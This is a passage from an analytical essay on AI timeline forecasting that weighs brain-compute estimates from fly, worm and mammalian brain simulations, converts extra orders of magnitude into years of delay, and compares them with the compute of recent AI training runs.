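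Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron attracted flies to salt, but the model predicted that it would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed this. In a separate grooming circuit, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to excite a cell they connect to directly.

Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested were correct. This figure somewhat overstates the model's predictive ability because it includes a screen of 106 cell types, in which the researchers activated each type and checked whether the proboscis moved. The model's predictions were correct for 101 of them, but only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting no movement would have been correct for 92. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, as 10 of the 11 were correct. Without the screen,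 its accuracy was 84%. Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, has since connected the model to a simulated body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which reproduces the company's account, gives the model's accuracy as 95%, apparently from the screen alone.

The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, neuropeptides and the animal's internal state, such as hunger. It also assumes that neurons are silent until something stimulates them. Several of its errors can be traced to these simplifications. It was wrong about a cell type called Phantom, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting other inhibitory cells, which has no effect in the model if those cells are already silent. It was also wrong about Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Disabling a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea cells had the same effect as silencing the cells.

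Adding baseline firing and slow chemical signals should take little extra compute, so these errors are poor evidence for a high brain estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives a figure of 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for neurons like those in Shiu's model, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s each. A brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s allows about that much per neuron. Replacing every fly neuron with a seven-layer network would have taken about a million times as much compute.

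### Why the worm remains unsolved

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces its full behaviour, which includes searching for food, learning to avoid harmful smells and something like sleep.

The most advanced worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 neurons in a body with 96 muscles. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long and includes 14 kinds of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical source much as a real one does. OpenWorm, a project running since 2011, can simulate basic crawling. Both model individual neurons in far more detail than the fly models do, yet they reproduce only a little of the worm's behaviour.

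Missing data limits simulations of the worm more than computing power does. Researchers have measured only some of the ion channels, so OpenWorm has to use values from other species. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody has recorded from 90% of a worm's neurons at once. Even at 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the whole worm would take 3e12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of what one AI processor could do in 2020.

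Researchers can also infer less from the worm's wiring than from that of the fly's feeding circuit. Many worm neurons don't spike, and the worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which no worm simulation includes. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated individual neurons and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested, because many bypassed the synapses.

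The worm therefore gives good reason to doubt that a wiring diagram is always enough. It gives little reason to raise estimates of the brain's computing power, because a model can fail when its builders don't know the right parameter values, however much compute each neuron gets.

### Simulations of mammalian brains

Mammalian simulations are much larger, but experimenters have tested them less thoroughly. These are some of the main ones in Zanichelli and colleagues' review.

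| Simulation | Neurons | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | What matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, Allen Institute (2020) | 231,000 | Detailed for 52,000, simple for the rest | Statistics from many experiments | Firing rates and preferences for the angle and direction of moving stripes |
| Rat touch cortex, Blue Brain Project (2024) | 4.2 million | Detailed, with many compartments | Guesses from which branches pass close together | Spontaneous activity and responses to whisker movement |
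| Human cerebellum, Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) | 68 billion | Simple spiking | Chance, weighted by distance | Firing rates during a reflex eye movement |
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues (2023) | 86 billion | Simple spiking | Brain scans | Brain-scan signals and ratings of emotional images |

The fly models were accurate because they used a measured map of the connections between individual neurons, and none of these simulations has one. They have also been tested only loosely. After Lu and colleagues fitted their model to brain scans, its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with the scans across the cortex. But each point in such a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so many different models could match it. Blue Brain's simulated activity is realistic, but here too, different combinations of neuron and synapse properties can produce the same overall pattern. These projects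 therefore don't show whether 86 billion simple neurons are enough for human abilities.

The cerebellum model ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer, which could perform 1.1e16 FLOP/s. Running it in real time on the same kind of hardware would take a machine rated at about 6.5e18 FLOP/s. Yet at 40 FLOP per millisecond each, the model's 68 billion simple neurons need only about 3e15 FLOP/s. Its synapses add to that, but much of the gap probably comes from storing data and moving it between processors, which Zanichelli and colleagues identify as the main hardware bottleneck for simulating mammalian brains. Lu's model used 14,012 graphics processors and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. A forecaster who estimates the brain's computing power from the size of such a machine will get far too high a number.

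For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 300,000 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on whether each neuron is modeled with one compartment or five. At the same rate, 86 billion human neurons would need 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. That is well above 1e15, but more than three orders of magnitude below 1e21.

### From flies to the human cortex

The lesson about wiring probably carries over to mammals. To test when a wiring diagram is informative, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that were given the same connections but not their strengths. The activity of the copied neurons had a correlation of 0.85 with the originals when each network had 10% of its possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. Mammal brains are sparsely connected, as fly brains are, so knowing which neurons connect should narrow down how a cortical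 circuit works.

The lesson about simple neurons applies less well to the human brain. Many cells in the fly's visual system are small enough to approximate well with one compartment. The modellers made an exception for CT1, a neuron that spans the whole optic lobe and has parts that act almost independently. They gave it a separate compartment for each of the 721 columns in two regions of the lobe. Large pyramidal neurons in the human cortex may also need multiple compartments, or even more detail, because of their NMDA receptors. But most human neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, for which a simple model is more plausible. If the other 17 billion or so neurons each needed 1e7 FLOP/s, about what the smallest accurate imitation of a rat neuron uses, they would add less than 2e17 FLOP/s in total.

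Learning is a bigger gap in the evidence. Both fly models have fixed connections while they run, and they cover brief tasks, such as seeing motion or starting to feed. Learning a trade over several years depends on changes at synapses that neither model includes, so we can't tell from them whether learning needs frequent updates at every synapse.

### Results that would separate the estimates

An informative next test would copy a piece of mammalian cortex using its real wiring. The MICrONS project has imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, close to the number in a fly's brain. It also recorded activity from the same tissue while the mouse was alive. The project has detected 523 million synapses, but by early 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output.

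| Test | Result that would favour about 1e15 | Result that would favour about 1e21 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the mouse tissue from neurons that use about 10,000 FLOP/s each | The copy responds to new scenes as the tissue did | The copy fails, and keeps improving as each neuron gets more compute, up to about 1e10 FLOP/s |
| Find the smallest network that predicts a neuron's spikes under natural input | Accurate networks keep getting smaller | The smallest accurate networks stay near 1e10 FLOP/s per neuron |
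| Simplify the dendrites in a model that performs a task | Performance barely changes, or a few extra operations restore it | Performance collapses, and no compact replacement restores it |
| Let the model learn a new task over days | A simple rule, applied when spikes arrive, is enough | Each synapse needs a costly chemical model at every time step |

The two columns are not equally easy to establish. One successful model made of simple neurons would show that little compute is enough for that circuit. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because the model's wiring, baseline activity or learning rule might be wrong, as in the worm. A successful detailed model wouldn't show that the detail is necessary, since a smaller model might work just as well. To support 1e21, researchers would have to get the rest of the biology right and still find that every low-compute neuron model fails. Existing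 experiments are far from showing this.

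## How many years an order of magnitude is worth

Experiments on small circuits give little reason to raise the brain estimate from 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s, but they don't rule out the higher figure. If it proved correct, the forecast delay would depend on how quickly AI developers' compute grows. A requirement six orders of magnitude higher delays AI by six years if compute grows tenfold a year, or by about twenty years if it only doubles each year.

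### The conversion rule

Developers can reach a requirement by using more hardware or by using it better. The quantity to track is therefore effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose the largest training run uses an amount E today, and this grows by a factor g every year. Developers reach a requirement R after t years, when E × g^t = R. Solving for t gives:

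t = log10(R / E) / log10(g)

If R rises by k orders of magnitude, the top of the fraction rises by k and nothing else changes, so:

delay in years = k / log10(g)

The denominator is the number of orders of magnitude that developers gain each year. E cancels out, so if growth is steady, the delay is the same whether AI was five years away or fifty.

The growth rate is harder to establish. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's model to include the effect of AI on AI research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts both assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data from 2020 to 2025 show 10.7-fold growth. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a review of Davidson's model, puts the assumed rate at 2.5-fold and the observed rate at about 12-fold.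 Cotra's trends after 2025 also come to about 2.5-fold a year, because spending that doubles every two years adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, while compute prices that halve every 2.5 years and algorithms that double in efficiency over the same period add 0.12 each.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders gained per year | Years per order | Delay from 6 orders | Delay from 10.8 orders |
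|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.40 | 2.5 | 15 years | 27 years |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 | 10.8 years | 19 years |
| 10.7-fold | 1.03 | 1.0 | 5.8 years | 10.5 years |

The last column applies to Cotra's neural-network anchors, in which a larger model also needs more data, so a change of six orders of magnitude in the brain estimate changes training compute by 10.8 orders. A millionfold revision to the brain estimate can therefore shift the forecast by about 6 to 27 years, depending on assumptions that are not about the brain.

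The rule works only if the requirement and the growth rate refer to the same algorithms. Cotra's requirement is for the algorithms of 2020, so later improvements count towards meeting it. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* leaves out algorithmic progress because it assumes that AI labs will be about as efficient as nature *at the time* they can afford nature's compute. If that takes twenty years and algorithms improve a millionfold in that time, the assumption implies that today's algorithms are far worse than nature's and that the improvement only makes up the difference. Cotra thought the assumption reasonable. A forecaster who adopts it should divide by the growth of physical compute alone. By Epoch AI's data, that was also 3.6-fold a year, so six orders of magnitude would again take 10.8 years.

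### How fast effective compute is growing

The observed 10.7-fold annual growth came from a 3.6-fold increase in physical compute and a 3-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year. Their total of 3.6-fold growth therefore implied 2.8-fold growth in physical compute, which was fairly close to the observed figure. Algorithms accounted for about three quarters of their error, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

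Cotra's main evidence was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than the 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. That adjustment explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68% a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 classifier had become easy.

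More recent estimates for language models are mostly close to the observed rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, which it later questions. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guesses that efficiency grows fourfold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it grows threefold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the difference between threefold and fourfold changes the time needed to gain six orders of magnitude by a little over half a year.

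*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, gives a much higher estimate. If algorithms became 60 times as efficient each year, six orders of magnitude would take only about two and a half years. A commenter objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with far less. The objection matters because forecasters need to know how quickly developers can reach new abilities, and that is harder than catching up with a wasteful model.

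Physical compute is still growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom had doubled between the second and third quarters of the year. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. But one quarter of shipments from one supplier is weak evidence about a long trend. Companies also use new chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the largest training run may grow more slowly than the chip supply.

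Measured performance suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's task lengths began growing 40% faster that October. If the index rose in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the first figure would nearly halve the number of years an order of magnitude takes. But the change came at about the time developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, and a new training method can raise scores for a few years without permanently changing how fast effective compute grows.

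### A change in probability

New evidence usually shifts a forecaster's probabilities across brain estimates, rather than replacing certainty about one with certainty about another. Suppose someone gives 95% probability to 1e15 FLOP/s and 5% to 1e21, then reads a persuasive paper on dendrites and moves to 70% and 30%. Assume for now that training compute rises in proportion to the brain estimate.

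| Part of the distribution | Before | After | Shift in orders | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1e15 | 1e15 | 0 | None | None |
| Average exponent | 15.3 | 16.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 90th percentile | 1e15 | 1e21 | 6 | 5.8 years | 10.8 years |

The average must be taken over exponents, because years depend on orders of magnitude. Moving a quarter of the probability up by six orders raises that average by 1.5 orders. If asked when AI will arrive, this person could truthfully say that their median date hasn't changed, that their average date is a year and a half later, or that the date by which they consider AI 90% likely is almost six years later.

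The median doesn't move only because the example has two possible values. A real forecast also includes uncertainty about everything else that affects the requirement. Suppose that, for either brain estimate, this other uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The two curves then overlap, and the same change in probability moves the median by 1.3 orders, the average by 1.5 and the 90th percentile by 3.0. At the faster growth rate, the corresponding delays are about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.9 years.

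The more uncertain a forecast already was, the less its late dates depend on the brain estimate, because it already allowed for very high computing requirements for other reasons. With the exponent of 1.8, the average would move by 2.7 orders of magnitude, or 2.6 years at the faster rate and 4.9 at the slower one. These delays are much smaller than those from replacing 1e15 with 1e21 outright.

### Compute levels that developers have already passed

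A distribution over requirements also has to reflect that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. If developers have trained models with 1e27 FLOP of effective compute and none was transformative, requirements below 1e27 look less likely. The simplest correction is to set their probability to zero and scale up the rest to total 100%. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Requirement, FLOP | Original probability | If 1e26 is ruled out | If 1e26 keeps half its weight |
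|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| 1e29 | 30% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 1e32 | 30% | 37.5% | 33% |
| 1e35 | 20% | 25% | 22% |

Ruling out 1e26 raises the average exponent from 30.5 to 31.6, while halving its weight raises it only to 31.0.

The gentler correction is often more appropriate. Davidson defines the requirement as the amount of compute with which experts could train the AI if they had two to five years to experiment with that amount. A level that developers passed only last year therefore hasn't been fully tested. For this reason, Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thinks that Cotra discounted low requirements too heavily. He thought a system from roughly the next generation, such as GPT-5, might be transformative.

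The same evidence bears on the brain estimate, but only weakly. Suppose that under the 1e15 estimate there was a 40% chance that existing training runs would have been enough, and under the 1e21 estimate there was none. Someone who started with 5% on the higher estimate should then move to:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 8%

A forecaster should make this correction only once. Davidson's simulations draw the requirement from Cotra's distribution, which already includes the correction. When a simulated set of assumptions implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, Davidson redrew the other assumptions but kept the requirement, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

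### When growth slows

The conversion rule assumes steady growth, but companies can't increase spending forever. Crox reports that spending on training has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys 35% to 60% more computation each year. If spending levelled off but hardware improved by 35% a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 4-fold a year. Six orders of magnitude would then take about ten years, or almost twenty if algorithmic gains also fell to 50% a year.

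The two slowdowns would probably come together. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a literature review and small-scale tests which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers couldn't discover them on small models and then scale them up. If so, algorithmic progress depends on a growing supply of chips.

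*Simplified bio-anchors* starts from about $10 million for the largest training run in 2020 and considers spending limits of $1 billion and $100 billion. Spending can therefore add two orders of magnitude under the lower limit and four under the higher, after which only cheaper computation helps. If computation per dollar grows 35% a year, and ignoring algorithmic progress, each further order takes almost eight years, so a millionfold revision moved one of the paper's dates by 46 years.

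Training runs also face physical limits. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at about 1e29 FLOP, data at about 1e30, and communication delays inside data centres at about 1e31. GPT-4 used about 3e25, which left room for training runs to grow by roughly four to six orders of magnitude. A revision that added 10.8 orders to the training requirement would use up all of that room, and better algorithms would have to make up the rest.

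Davidson's simulations show the effect on a whole forecast, because he ran them with a median requirement of 1e36 FLOP and again with 1e31, five orders of magnitude lower.

| Percentile | Date of full automation, median requirement 1e31 | Date of full automation, median requirement 1e36 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2027 | 2030 | About 3 years |
| 50th | 2034 | 2043 | About 10 years |
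| 80th | 2044 | 2070 | About 26 years |
| 90th | 2055 | 2100 or later | At least 45 years |

Each additional order of magnitude in the requirement delays the median date by about two years, close to the rule's result for 3.6-fold growth. In simulations with late dates, the delay is five years or more, because they run past the period of rapid growth in spending. The long tail of late dates also makes the mean later than the median. For the higher requirement, the full results in *Monte Carlo analysis* have a median date of 2043 and a mean of 2051. Someone who doubts that AI will arrive this century therefore has more reason to care about the brain estimate than someone who expects it within ten years.

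### When AI does some of the research

The opposite can happen if AI speeds up the work of improving AI. At each time step, Davidson's model multiplies software quality, computation per dollar and spending to find the effective compute of the largest training run. It then calculates the share of tasks AI can perform at that level. AI takes over this share of research on chips and algorithms, which raises the growth rate for the next step.

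The model needs an assumption about how much more compute full automation takes than partial automation. Davidson's best guess is that AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, after training with 1e32 FLOP, and all of them with 1e36. He considers this gap of four orders of magnitude very uncertain and thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. As evidence for a larger gap, he notes that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with four orders of magnitude less compute than others. As evidence for a smaller one, he notes that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains.

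Partial automation helps because people can concentrate on whatever AI can't yet do. If AI performs a share x of the tasks, and people move to the remainder, output rises by at least:

1 / (1 − x)

Automating half the tasks thus at least doubles output. AI can also do much more of the work in its half than people did, but the unautomated half then limits progress. Under Davidson's preferred assumption about this bottleneck, the largest possible gain is the cube of this minimum, or eightfold. In a shorter account, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times.

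In Davidson's model, crossing the four-order gap takes about 12 years with human researchers alone and about 5 with AI doing a growing share of the research. An order of magnitude inside the gap therefore takes roughly 40% as long with AI's help as without it.

As in *GATE*, the delay from a higher brain estimate depends on which tasks need the extra compute. Suppose progress before the gap is 3.6-fold a year, so an order of magnitude takes 1.8 years. If the higher estimate applies to all tasks, each extra order of magnitude adds the full 1.8 years, because AI starts helping with research later. If it applies only to the hardest tasks, each extra order of magnitude adds about 0.7 years.

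Davidson compares the two models at three levels of difficulty, using the algorithms of 2020.

| Training requirement, FLOP | Gap between 20% and full automation | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 orders | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 orders | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 orders | 2062 | 2050 |

In Cotra's model, the first three extra orders of magnitude add 7 years and the next three add 12, because growth slows. In Davidson's, each set of three adds 6 years, partly because he widens the gap as the requirement rises, so AI starts contributing relatively early. The last row may contain an error, since Davidson gives the difference between its two dates as 8 years when they are 12 years apart. If his own date should be 2054, the second three add 10 years in his model, and research automation offsets much less of the slowdown.

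The speed-up may also be smaller because experiments need chips as well as researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress either, because they duplicate one another's work. The speed-up may also come late. In Crox's main scenario, AI help barely changes the overall pace until AI can do more than 80% of the research. A forecaster who relies on the speed-up to offset a higher compute requirement has to assume that it begins before most of the extra orders of magnitude are covered, and Davidson's model only moderately supports that assumption.

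### What hindsight shows about the inputs

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, and their effects can be separated. Crox replaced the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's, and lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, reasoning that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Growth rates | Requirement, FLOP | Date of full automation |
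|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | 1e36 | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's | 1e36 | Late 2034 |
| Davidson's | 2e32 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's | 2e32 | Late 2028 |

Crox also considers slower and faster scenarios, and settles on about 2030 overall. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this with Davidson's 2043 and credits the whole change to Epoch AI's numbers. That overstates the effect of the growth rates, which on their own bring the date forward by between five and six years from the 2040 given by the interactive version of the model. The lower requirement has a larger effect in both pairs of rows.

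The table also gives a check on the conversion rule. Lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 removes 3.7 orders. At Davidson's growth rates this saves 8 years, close to the roughly 9 that the rule predicts for 2.5-fold growth. At Epoch AI's rates it saves about 6 years, but the rule predicts only 3.4 for 12-fold growth. The rule probably falls short there because Davidson's model limits the share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use, and the rapid growth ends once a run reaches that limit. One year per order at recent growth rates is therefore probably too low for a requirement that is still many orders away.

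The error about algorithmic progress changed the forecast as much as a large revision of the brain estimate would have. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3 about twelve orders of magnitude below the training requirement. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes 21.6 years. Correcting only algorithmic progress, from 30% to 200% a year, raises growth to 8.3-fold a year and cuts the time to 13 years, a difference of about eight and a half years. To delay AI by as much in the original forecast, the training requirement would need to be 4.7 orders of magnitude higher. With the exponent of 1.8, that means raising the brain estimate about 400-fold.

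A millionfold upward revision would still have mattered more if accepted with certainty, since it adds 10.8 or 19 years at the original growth rate. But raising confidence in the higher estimate from 5% to 30% adds only 2.7 or 4.9 years on average, so checking the assumption about algorithms would probably have improved the forecast more than spending the same time reading about dendrites.

Hobbhahn identified this weakness in 2022, arguing that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed and that her model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had given a 50% chance each to 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth a year. If AI required twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, it would then have been expected around 2042 at the slower rate and around 2032 at the faster one. A model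 with only the slower rate leaves out the earlier date, however wide its distribution over requirements. It also makes the delay implied by a new brain estimate look more certain than it is.

Hobbhahn's version of the model had a median of 2036, compared with about 2052 in Cotra's. Part of the change came from assuming that AI would need about a third of the brain's FLOP/s, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's FLOP/s. This is equivalent to dividing the brain estimate by about 30. Under the conversion rule, with an exponent of 1.8 and 3.6-fold annual growth, that brings the median forward by about five years, or about a third of the difference between the two medians. By December 2023, Hobbhahn's median had moved again, to 2030 or earlier.

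By then, Cotra had moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. At 3.6-fold annual growth, forecasters would have to lower their estimate of the training requirement by more than five orders of magnitude to bring the date forward by ten years.

An error in the growth rate matters less as AI gets closer to the requirement. Using 3.6-fold annual growth instead of 10.7-fold changes the arrival date by ten years when twelve orders of magnitude remain, but by only two and a half when three remain. Adding six orders to the requirement delays arrival by 5.8 years at the faster rate, regardless of how many remained before the revision. Forecasters in 2020 therefore had the most to gain from better growth rates, but for anyone who now thinks AI is only a few orders away, an error in the requirement could change the date more.

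## What existing AI systems show about the compute required

When an AI system does a job that people do, the compute it used is enough for that job, however much the brain uses. AI systems now do a good deal of expert work, so forecasters can check estimates of the compute required against these systems as well as against the brain.

### A lifetime of brain activity and a training run

A person aged about 32 has lived for a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, that person's brain has performed 1e24 FLOP. At 2e21 FLOP/s, the estimate from replacing every neuron with a seven-layer network, it has performed 2e30 FLOP. Today's largest training runs use an amount of compute between these two totals.

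Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, as the largest training run it knows of, but its later estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which The New York Times used in a graphic, is nearly 1e27 FLOP. That is more than 50 million times the compute used to train GPT-1 in 2018, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026).

| Training run | FLOP | Time a brain would take at 1e15 FLOP/s | Time a brain would take at 2e21 FLOP/s |
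|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 630 years | 3 hours |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 1e26 | Under 3,200 years | Under 14 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 16,000 years | 3 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 1e27 | 32,000 years | 6 days |

Training GPT-6 Astra took about a thousand lifetimes of brain computation on the lower estimate, but less than a newborn's brain performs in its first week on the higher one. The brain estimate was about 2e17 FLOP/s when it used the smallest accurate imitation of a neuron and excluded the cerebellum. A lifetime at that rate is 2e26 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Grok 4.

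Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to publish the real ones. The Claude figure comes from a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which backslashN (2026) discusses on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. It includes the training that follows a model's first pass through text. Epoch AI had estimated 1.5e26 FLOP for an older model, Claude Opus 4, and marked the figure as speculative. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had guessed 3e26 for the Opus 4 series. He lowered his guess after McCandlish's statement, but still thinks Anthropic's larger Fable model may have taken 3e26. Errors of this size matter little because the two brain estimates differ by a factor of two million.

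Companies also have unreleased models, but the size of their data centres limits how much compute could have gone into training them. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates one such limit at about 1.3e27 FLOP, which is what 200,000 H100 processors drawing 300 megawatts would perform in three months at 40% of their top speed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be capable of more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. At that rate, about 4.5e27 FLOP a month, the site would need 37 years to reach 2e30 FLOP.

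### The compute behind a sentence

Running compute takes more guesswork. A language model writes in tokens, about two to a word, and spends roughly 2 FLOP per token on each active parameter, meaning each one it uses for that token. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 series has about 450 billion active parameters. People talk at about 200 words a minute, or 6.7 tokens a second. A model of that size working at the speed of conversation needs:

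2 × 4.5e11 × 6.7 ≈ 6e12 FLOP/s

That is less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's brain estimate. At 50 tokens a second, which is faster than people read, the model would need 4.5e13 FLOP/s. Both figures leave out the computation used to refer back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the document. A model may also write out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning is a hundred times as long as the answer, producing the answer at talking speed takes 6e14 FLOP/s, which is still below Carlsmith's estimate.

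The same sum gives a rough idea of what a famous proof took. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), although a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit for the method. Suppose each agent was a model of the size above, writing 50 tokens a second:

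10,000 × 4.5e13 × 316,800 seconds ≈ 1.4e23 FLOP

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would take four and a half years to perform that much computation, a believable time for a mathematician to spend on a hard problem. A brain running at 2e21 FLOP/s would take 71 seconds, or two hours if the agents really used a hundred times as much computation. If the higher brain estimate is right, a mathematician's brain must use nearly all of its computation for something other than mathematics, or use it very inefficiently.

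Similar results came in October, when Anthropic and OpenAI separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time computers need to solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

AI systems have done less well on everyday work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from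 its own staff. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### The compensation argument

Forecasts that start from the brain use some version of this product:

requirement = brain estimate × relative cost

The compute that AI needs for a job equals the compute the brain uses for it, multiplied by the number of FLOP AI needs per brain FLOP. Nobody can measure this ratio without first knowing how much compute the brain uses. But once AI does the job, the compute it used is an upper limit on the compute required. If a model holds a conversation on 6e12 FLOP/s, the ratio is at most 6e-3 if the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, and at most 3e-9 if it runs at 2e21. A forecaster who learns that the brain does more computing than expected should therefore lower the ratio proportionally and leave the estimate of the compute needed for conversation unchanged.

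To extend the argument to jobs that AI can't do yet, a forecaster has to assume that AI would need about as much compute for them, relative to the brain, as it needs for the jobs it can do. Suppose a job occupies 1% of the brain and AI does it with 1e13 FLOP/s. Matching the whole brain should then take about 1e15 FLOP/s, regardless of how many FLOP/s the brain itself performs. The forecaster needs to know what share of the brain the job occupies, which is hard to estimate, but doesn't need to know how much computing goes on inside a synapse.

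The energy use of brains and AI systems can be compared without counting the brain's operations. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by the speed of conversation and gets about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on ordinary AI processors used clearly less. The brain's 6 joules also power vision, balance and regulation of the body, but Olin-Ammentorp counts the full amount because a person can't switch those functions off.

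The processors in the 300-megawatt example perform about 1.3e12 FLOP per joule. The brain performs 5e13 per joule if its total is 1e15 FLOP/s, and 1e20 if its total is 2e21. On the higher estimate, the brain performs about 75 million times as many operations per joule as the processors, yet still uses more energy per word. That could be true if most of its operations contribute little to producing words. But a higher estimate of the brain's total then implies that each operation contributes less, on average, to a task machines already do.

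The comparison favours machines in one respect. Loading a model's parameters from memory takes a lot of energy, so data centres batch requests, loading the parameters once for many users. The brain is efficient while attending to one conversation, but a model serving a single user would lose much of its advantage.

The resources AI needs relative to the brain also change with time. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, so a model that previously took 3e26 FLOP to train would now take about 1e26. The compute used by the first AI system to succeed at a task is therefore only an upper limit on what the task requires, and often well above it.

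### One success and two hypotheses

A small calculation shows how much an AI system's success should weaken the influence of a brain estimate. Suppose that either a training run of 1e27 FLOP is enough for an AI to do mathematical research, or it takes at least 1e30. A forecaster gives the first hypothesis 70% if they estimate the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s, but only 10% if they estimate it at 1e21. Then a model trained with about 1e27 FLOP solves a major open problem.

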